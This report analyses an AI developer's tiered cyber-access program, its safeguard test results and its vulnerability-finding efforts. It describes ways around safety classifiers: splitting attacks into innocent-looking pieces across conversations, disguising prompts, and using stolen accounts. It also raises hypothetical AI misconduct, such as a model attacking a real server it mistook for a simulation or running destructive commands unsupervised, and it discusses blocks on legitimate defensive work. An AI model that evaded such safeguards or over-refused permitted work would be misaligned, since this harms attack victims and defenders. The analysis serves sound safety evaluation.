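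OpenAI has since had more reason to check users carefully. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

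Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs are broadly similar, with tighter limits for the public and wider access for verified defenders. These accounts of OpenAI's program don't show whether it now has anything like Anthropic's evidence routes, user limits or reviews with the government, so they can't show which company vets people more strictly.

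## What each tier blocks in Anthropic's test, and what the test leaves out

Anthropic published a test of the tiers with its October announcement. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted simulated multi-stage attacks under different levels of access. The safeguards in Defense Access stopped nearly all of the attacks, while those in Red Team Access stopped none. The test probably didn't include the acts that remain forbidden even in the higher tiers.

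### What no tier allows

Anthropic's December help page prohibits these activities in every tier:

- destroying data or devices on a large scale
- knocking systems offline with denial-of-service attacks
- causing damage in the physical world
- extorting people or organizations
- interfering in elections
- anything that the user openly says is meant to do harm

The list isn't complete, and Anthropic's general usage policy also applies to members in full.

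Classifiers don't always block prohibited uses. A classifier has a fair chance of recognizing a command that encrypts every file on a company's servers, because the command looks much the same whoever gives it. Extortion is harder to spot, because a ransom demand can be a short, polite email, and a red team might write a fake one for an exercise. The rule about stated intent misses careful criminals, because they won't state theirs.

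Red Team Access still blocks, in real time, actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, gives deploying ransomware and damaging physical systems as examples.

A ransomware gang with a stolen Red Team account could still use Claude to break in and reach the victim's backups, then encrypt them with its own software. The block keeps Claude from doing the damage itself, but it does little to stop a gang that has got that far. It may be more useful against accidents, such as an AI agent trying a destructive command on a live server after working alone for hours.

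### How the attack exercises work

The test used CyScenarioBench, a set of exercises from the AI security company Irregular. Most cyber tests for AI models consist of short, separate tasks, such as writing a piece of code or analyzing a network. Irregular argues in *CyScenarioBench* that a model can pass all of these and still fail at a real attack, which requires it to choose between routes, remember which password opens which machine and recover from its own mistakes.

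Irregular studies real incidents to work out what decisions the attackers faced and what limited them. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires, and builds a new simulated network to match. The network has working applications, internal wikis, old systems and configuration mistakes, and its security software reacts to what the model does. Simulated employees, some warier than others, respond to the model's attempts to trick them. In some scenarios, the model has to find a password in the recording of a meeting.

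Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the solutions in training, but this also prevents outsiders from seeing what the attacks in Anthropic's test involved. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a real company's defenses and staff, and that the exercises don't yet properly cover several AI agents attacking together.

The lack of realism matters more for measuring skill than for measuring safeguards. If the simulated defenses are too weak, Opus 5.5 will look more dangerous than it is. But a classifier examines the model's requests and responses, which should look much the same whether the network is real or simulated.

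### The results

Todd and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) give the same figures, and The Hacker News identifies the model as Opus 5.5.

| Access to Opus 5.5 | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | All, at the first prompt | None |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | At most 4 of 50, if a block ends the trial |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
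| No safeguards | None | Same rate as Red Team Access |

Anthropic concluded that its evaluations "give us confidence that we can make advanced cyber capabilities safely available" to more defenders. The test partly supports this for Defense Access, because someone who stole a hospital analyst's account and told Claude to carry out an entire attack on another company would usually fail.

In the test, the safeguards for Red Team Access stopped nothing, and Opus 5.5 can evidently carry out an attack. Red teams need that capability, but a criminal with the same access would get the same help. Any protection against attacks of this kind therefore has to come from vetting and monitoring.

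The exercises probably included no ransomware deployment or physical damage, since Red Team Access is supposed to block both and nothing was blocked. If so, the test provides no evidence on whether those remaining blocks work.

The test also can't distinguish Red Team Access from Specialized Access, the top tier, for which Anthropic published no result. Red Team Access blocked none of the 50 exercises, so a less restrictive tier couldn't block fewer. To show what Specialized Access adds, Anthropic would need exercises that Red Team Access blocks, perhaps ones involving the software that controls a power grid.

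### How much 50 trials can show

Defense Access did not block four of the 50 trials, or 8%. Fifty trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such attacks it lets through runs from about 3% to 19%.

It is doubtful, though, that the trials were independent. The Hacker News refers to 50 tasks, but Todd refers to 50 trials, which could include repeated attempts at the same scenario. If Opus 5.5 attempted ten scenarios five times each, all four unblocked trials could come from a single scenario that the classifiers handle badly. The test would then be closer to a sample of ten than of 50, and the uncertainty would be larger.

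Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 completed 68% of its trials. At that rate, about three of the four unblocked attacks would have succeeded.

On the other hand, a criminal can try more than once. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8% chance of success, would give a 57% chance that at least one gets past the safeguards. Real attempts would be less independent, because a classifier that detects an attack once will probably detect it again. A string of blocked attacks should also attract a reviewer's attention.

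A count of blocked trials also doesn't measure how much Claude helped before each block. The public model stopped at the first prompt, before it had helped at all. But if a Defense Access user gets a working password from Claude and is blocked one step later, the user still has the password.

Irregular also did not design the exercises to test whether a clever user can disguise an attack. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards in June, and a skilled attacker with a Defense Access account would presumably look for similar ones. The 8% rate therefore better describes fairly open attacks than attacks by a determined opponent.

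The small sample matters less for Red Team Access. Classifiers that stopped one attack in 20 would still stop none in a set of 50 about 8% of the time, but such a low block rate wouldn't change the conclusion that the tier depends on vetting and monitoring.

The test covers only Opus 5.5, although members of every tier can also use Mythos. The classifiers may work equally well on both models, but the results don't show whether they do.

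### Honest work that the safeguards block

CyScenarioBench contains only attacks, so safeguards that blocked every request, even legitimate ones, would get a perfect score. The public model's result is close to this extreme, since its safeguards also block much defensive work.

Defense Access blocked 46 attacks, but the published result doesn't include the share of permitted work that the tier blocks by mistake. The result is consistent with a rate of one request in a hundred or one in three. The tier would be well worth using for a hospital's responders at the lower rate, but at the higher rate they would have gone through an identity check and accepted data retention for a tool they can't rely on during an emergency.

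User reports don't show how often approved members get blocked today. Van de Meer's log analysis triggered the safeguards in September, before the tiers existed, and AppSec Santa's researcher had the same trouble in the spring. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a block in April, when its author asked Claude Code to look for patterns in material from Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes. All three users ran into the ordinary safeguards, not those for approved members. People are also more likely to write about a block than about a request that went through.

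In December, Anthropic warned members about blocks on allowed work, which confirms that the problem continues. It also warned about refusals, which come from the model itself, so they could persist even if Anthropic fixed the classifiers. The help page gives no rate for blocks or refusals.

Measuring the rate wouldn't be especially hard. Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers and other clients, counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that Scale writes four versions of a request on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Anthropic could do this for each tier. For example, Defense Access should allow a request to explain how a piece of ransomware spreads, but not a request to spread it through a named company's network.

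The security company GreyNoise launched another suitable test in November. Its AI Cyber Index gives 46 models 145 defensive problems, in which they write rules to detect network attacks or malicious files, or investigate what an attacker did. GreyNoise checks whether each answer works by running it against recorded data, and reports how often models refuse. People join Defense Access to do these kinds of tasks, so running the same problems with and without the tier would show how much of the blocked work the tier restores.

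### Approved accounts in the wrong hands

The test measures what happens once someone has access. It does not measure how often the wrong person gets access, which is the more important question for Red Team Access.

Scale's graders ignore a user's claim to be a penetration tester and score the request itself, because attackers invent such claims. Anthropic instead checks the claim and relaxes the safeguards for approved accounts. This is better for honest testers, who no longer have to justify their requests to the model, but anyone who takes over a tester's session also gets the relaxed safeguards.

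In the exercises, Claude completed 34 of 50 attacks with Red Team Access and at most four with Defense Access. This gives a rough idea of how much more useful a Red Team account would be to a thief, which is a good reason for the higher tier's stricter login rules.

A thief could still do real harm with a stolen Defense Access account. Someone who can do most of an attack alone might want Claude only to explain how a piece of malware avoids detection or to confirm that a flaw is real, and the tier permits both. Oathout and colleagues note that attackers split a job into pieces that each look innocent, so Scale judges the whole conversation. But an attacker could also spread the pieces over several conversations or several AI models.

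Dishonest insiders are harder still to test for. A tester who attacks a client with permission and one who attacks a stranger can send Claude the same requests, so testing only the model's behavior can't distinguish them. Anthropic could test the people and procedures around the model. It could hire a security firm to apply through a front company, try to take over a willing member's account, or attack a practice network that the member never mentioned. It could then publish how many attempts succeeded and how long reviewers took to notice. Those results would be more useful for evaluating Red Team Access than another run of CyScenarioBench.

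Known cases of misuse are a poor substitute for such tests, because a thief has reason to stay quiet and a firm whose account was stolen may not know it or may not want its clients to find out.

### Harm from the model itself

A member can be honest, keep its accounts secure and still have Claude attack the wrong system. Suppose a red team tells Claude it's in a simulation, but a wrong setting has connected the practice network to the internet. Claude could then break into a real company's server, and it might carry on even after seeing signs that the server was real. Stricter vetting wouldn't prevent this, but the outbound network controls that the two higher tiers require could, if the team set them to block everything outside the practice network. Anthropic's published results count only blocked and completed attacks, so they don't show whether Opus 5.5 would notice such a mistake and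 stop.

### Whether attackers can simply use open-weight models

These precautions are useful only if keeping Claude from criminals makes a difference. Critics can reply that criminals don't need Claude because they can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run it. A criminal who runs such a model on a private computer faces no identity check, outside monitoring or account ban. If these models are good enough, Anthropic's safeguards mostly inconvenience defenders.

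Scale's results support part of this argument. In September 2026, the company gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model counted an answer as a violation if it was both offensive and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%.

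Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits if readers think that models need more of it. But Oathout and colleagues also object to some refusals. They argue that refusing to explain a port scanner, a tool that finds which services on a network accept connections, protects nobody, because an attacker will get the answer from a more permissive model.

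The 44% figure measures willingness rather than skill, and a model might agree to write an exploit but produce one that doesn't work. Each test was a single prompt and a single answer, so it doesn't show whether the open-weight model could break into a network and work around problems along the way. CyScenarioBench comes closer to measuring that skill, but the published comparison covers only versions of Opus 5.5.

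BB Arena (2026) does compare models' skill, and its results support the critics' argument. It runs each model as an agent against 100 practice websites and programming interfaces, without source code or hints, and counts an exercise as solved only if the agent proves all four steps of the attack. As of November 25, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved, a negligible lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, which had solved 21.

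That tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The only Claude models in the ranking are Opus 5 and the small Haiku 5.5, so it leaves out Opus 5.5 and Mythos, which the program offers. Opus 5's own safeguards may also have lowered its score, whereas a Red Team member would face fewer blocks. BB Arena sells practice exercises for training AI models, so it has some interest in showing that the exercises are hard.

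The most capable closed models have advanced quickly. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. This result doesn't measure how far behind open-weight models are, but an attacker would have reason to want the models that can beat the range.

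Attackers' past choices are also evidence against the objection. According to Oathout and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The group could certainly have run one of the open-weight models available then, but it used Claude despite the risk that Anthropic would notice, and Anthropic did notice. Open-weight models have improved since, so the same group might choose differently now.

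The objection is strongest for simple requests. Blocking an explanation or a basic scan slows defenders down and barely hinders attackers, so there is good reason to loosen the restrictions on the public models and make Defense Access easy to get. The objection is much weaker for long attacks that Claude can run largely by itself, because a better model may still turn a failed intrusion into a successful one. But if an open-weight model becomes able to do what Mythos does, restricting Mythos will protect far fewer people.

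## The Anthropic Cyber Mission and how the program relates to it

A stronger model helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. On October 8, two days after opening the three tiers, Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission, a long-term effort to give defenders tools, research and other resources. It began with the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect systems such as power grids and waterworks, and OSS Scanner, which searches open-source software for flaws free of charge.

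In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Project Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the work of confirming, reporting and patching them. On CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

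The largest figures come from Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found 5,500 more by scanning open-source code between April and October, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. More than 33,000 had so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners, so it called the figures a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate would be too high if the surveyed partners were the most active ones. Reuters didn't report how many partners answered, who rated the flaws or how many had been fixed.

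Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own scans, because the company publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. The security company VulnCheck has been tracking both. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked "fixed". By November 2, there were 37,966 findings, 7,349 ledger entries and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings. The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all findings, or 3% of ledger entries.

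| Fixed flaws as a share of | Early September (202 fixed) | November 2 (217 fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| All findings by the models | 0.8% of 26,153 | 0.6% of 37,966 |
| Findings that reviewers confirmed | 4.4% of 4,576 | 3.6% of 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7.4% of 2,736 | 3.0% of 7,349 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 8.8% of 2,298 | 4.1% of 5,304 |

The last row is a better measure of how often a report leads to a fix than VulnCheck's figure, which divides fixes by all findings. VulnCheck calls its result "a staggering failure," but maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so that figure mostly reflects Anthropic's backlog. The share in the last row is still low, although many of the reports were only weeks old in November. The true November share is probably somewhat higher, because VulnCheck noticed an apparent bug in the ledger that inflates the number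 of reported flaws.

The ledger also seems to miss fixes. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, about twice the ledger's count. Using that number, the share of confirmed flaws fixed would have been 9%. None of these percentages apply to the partners' 129,000 flaws, which are counted separately.

Between the two updates, Anthropic's models added about 11,800 findings to the backlog, while reviewers got through fewer than 1,400. At that pace, they would need more than four years to review the findings already waiting.

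While a flaw waits for review, other researchers can find it, and so can attackers. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck attributes partly to findings sitting for too long. Some of the rise may be duplicates that were recorded late, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

Many of the flaws may also be less serious than they appear. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If Claude also supplied the ratings behind the 33,000 figure, that number could shrink considerably.

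Attackers have so far made little known use of the published flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE catalog to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. In October, *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reported one of these cases, a critical flaw in a file-sharing server that lets an attacker skip the login and run commands. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic has exaggerated the danger. The low rate is some evidence for that, but it includes only detected attacks, and many of the entries are only months old. It also leaves out the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't published, for which users may have no patch.

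### The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

Anthropic designed this program for companies that already protect infrastructure on behalf of its operators. The eleven founding partners are four consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), five security companies (CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) and two equipment makers (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation). They will use Anthropic's models and engineers to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems, according to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026).

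The program concentrates on operational technology, meaning the controllers, software and networks that run physical equipment. Such equipment is hard to patch (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*), so telling a waterworks about another flaw in its pump controller doesn't help much by itself. Someone who knows the plant has to decide whether to patch the controller at the next shutdown, disconnect it from other computers or replace it.

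Anthropic concedes that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix." On-site engineers could help with some of these problems, but Sabin notes that it's unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting service. Anthropic also didn't specify who pays for the computing.

Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn which strategies work, according to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026). Neither Johnson nor Sabin describes a way for other companies to apply. A utility would presumably benefit as a customer of one of the partners. Anthropic has run a similar program for state, local, tribal and territorial governments since June, and has given models and technical support to more than half of US states.

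### OSS Scanner

OSS Scanner has an open sign-up. A project's core maintainers submit a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) to add their project to Anthropic's list on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, an older free service that tests open-source programs automatically. Anthropic looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, especially projects that many other programs depend on or that process data from strangers. New projects usually don't qualify.

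Anthropic scans the code on its own computers and emails the maintainers a bundle of reports. Each report describes a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a patch. Later scans check new code and look for flaws that earlier ones missed. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave.

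No person checks these reports before Anthropic sends them. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner, but they have to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers can't keep up with. For that reason, Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It also doesn't start the usual 90-day countdown to publication for an unchecked finding, but may start it if its reviewers later confirm the flaw. Constantin reports that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000.

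Penetration testers assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scanner across 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

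The results for curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, were much less impressive. Its maintainers joined in late October, and on November 5 they received 45 reports of vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes. The scanner had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. The maintainers' verdicts were:

- five vulnerabilities, all of low severity
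- 36 ordinary bugs with no security impact
- three reports that didn't describe a bug at all
- one report that was completely wrong, whose suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about

The two results are compatible because the testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, and curl received none of those. Curl's maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports are high quality, since 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but that the scanner labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. About 80% of its reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

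Even accurate reports took a lot of work. Stenberg found them far too long, and maintainers usually had to write the fixes themselves. By November 18, eleven of the bugs were still open. He wrote that curl might reconsider its participation if the findings stay this trivial.

### The Defender Advantage Fund

Open-source projects often depend on volunteers who have little time for this work. In August, before it announced the Mission, Anthropic created the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organizations that help such projects. Its grants support three kinds of work:

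- patching current vulnerabilities in widely used projects
- automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy
- making software resistant to whole classes of attack

Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and promised to share details of the first recipients within weeks.

Credits pay for the use of Claude, not for a maintainer's time, so curl's maintainers would gain little from credits that only produced more reports. Claude would help them more if it could reliably sort the reports and write patches that needed little correction. Anthropic's long-term goal for the Mission is to automate most of that work. In the meantime, cash might help some projects more than credits. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations through Glasswing, much less than the value of the fund's credits.

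### Whether participants need a tier

Anthropic says the Cyber Verification Program gives approved professionals access to its models with fewer blocks, while the Mission supplies tools, research and resources. The launch reports by Sabin, Johnson and Pogorelec don't mention a tier as a condition for joining either part of the Mission, or describe any route from one effort into the other.

| Effort | What Anthropic supplies | Who takes part |
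|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Permission to use Claude with fewer cyber blocks | Security teams and researchers that apply and pass vetting |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Models, on-site engineers and threat research | Eleven founding partners, working for infrastructure operators |
| OSS Scanner | Free scans and reports | Established open-source projects whose maintainers sign up |
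| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in Claude credits | Organizations that help secure open-source projects |

Maintainers almost certainly don't need a tier to use OSS Scanner, because Anthropic runs the model itself and eligibility depends on the project's importance, not the maintainers' login security or offensive skills. This fits Anthropic's August argument that giving people finished results is safer than giving them direct access to a model. A maintainer who wants to use Claude to investigate a report could apply separately for Defense Access.

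The infrastructure program is harder to judge because its partners use the models on customers' systems. Under the ordinary rules of the Cyber Verification Program, a partner that wanted fewer blocks for this work would need both a tier and approval for external use. At least three partners, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Hitachi, were already in Glasswing and due to receive Specialized Access, so they would need only the approval. Anthropic might also have made separate arrangements with the partners.

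Glasswing is the clearest link between the Cyber Verification Program and the Mission. The program took over Glasswing's model access in October, and the Mission now offers the kind of practical help that Glasswing's results showed defenders needed.

### What a small water utility could get

The small water utility described earlier could benefit from both efforts. With Defense Access, its two security staff use Claude to investigate intrusions and check for flaws, and they have to make any repairs themselves. The utility pays for the usage.

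Suppose the utility also pays Dragos to monitor the plant's network. With Anthropic's support, Dragos could look for flaws in the pump controllers and plan repairs for the next shutdown. It might also practice attacks on a simulated plant to see whether the alarms work. The utility's own staff couldn't expect to do this with Defense Access, because imitating attackers falls under Red Team Access. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 reconstruct attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that they estimated this took three hours instead of several weeks. The experiment didn't measure how quickly a plant could fix the weaknesses the attacks exposed.

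OSS Scanner would help the utility only indirectly. The utility's remote-access software might contain curl, for example. If a scan leads to a fix in curl, the software's vendor still has to include the fix in an update, and the utility has to install it.

Many small utilities can't afford a company like Dragos, and they have lost some free help. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the US cybersecurity agency was ending those services, which an industry representative blamed on severe budget cuts. In October, Accenture, Dragos and the training organization SANS Institute started a separate $10 million initiative for up to 500 US utilities with annual revenue under $100 million. The organizers say that 97% of utilities fall below that limit, according to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to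 help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026). Participants get free monitoring tools, help installing them and staff training. The town's utility might gain more from that help than from Defense Access, because Claude can find flaws in an afternoon that its two security staff would need months to fix.
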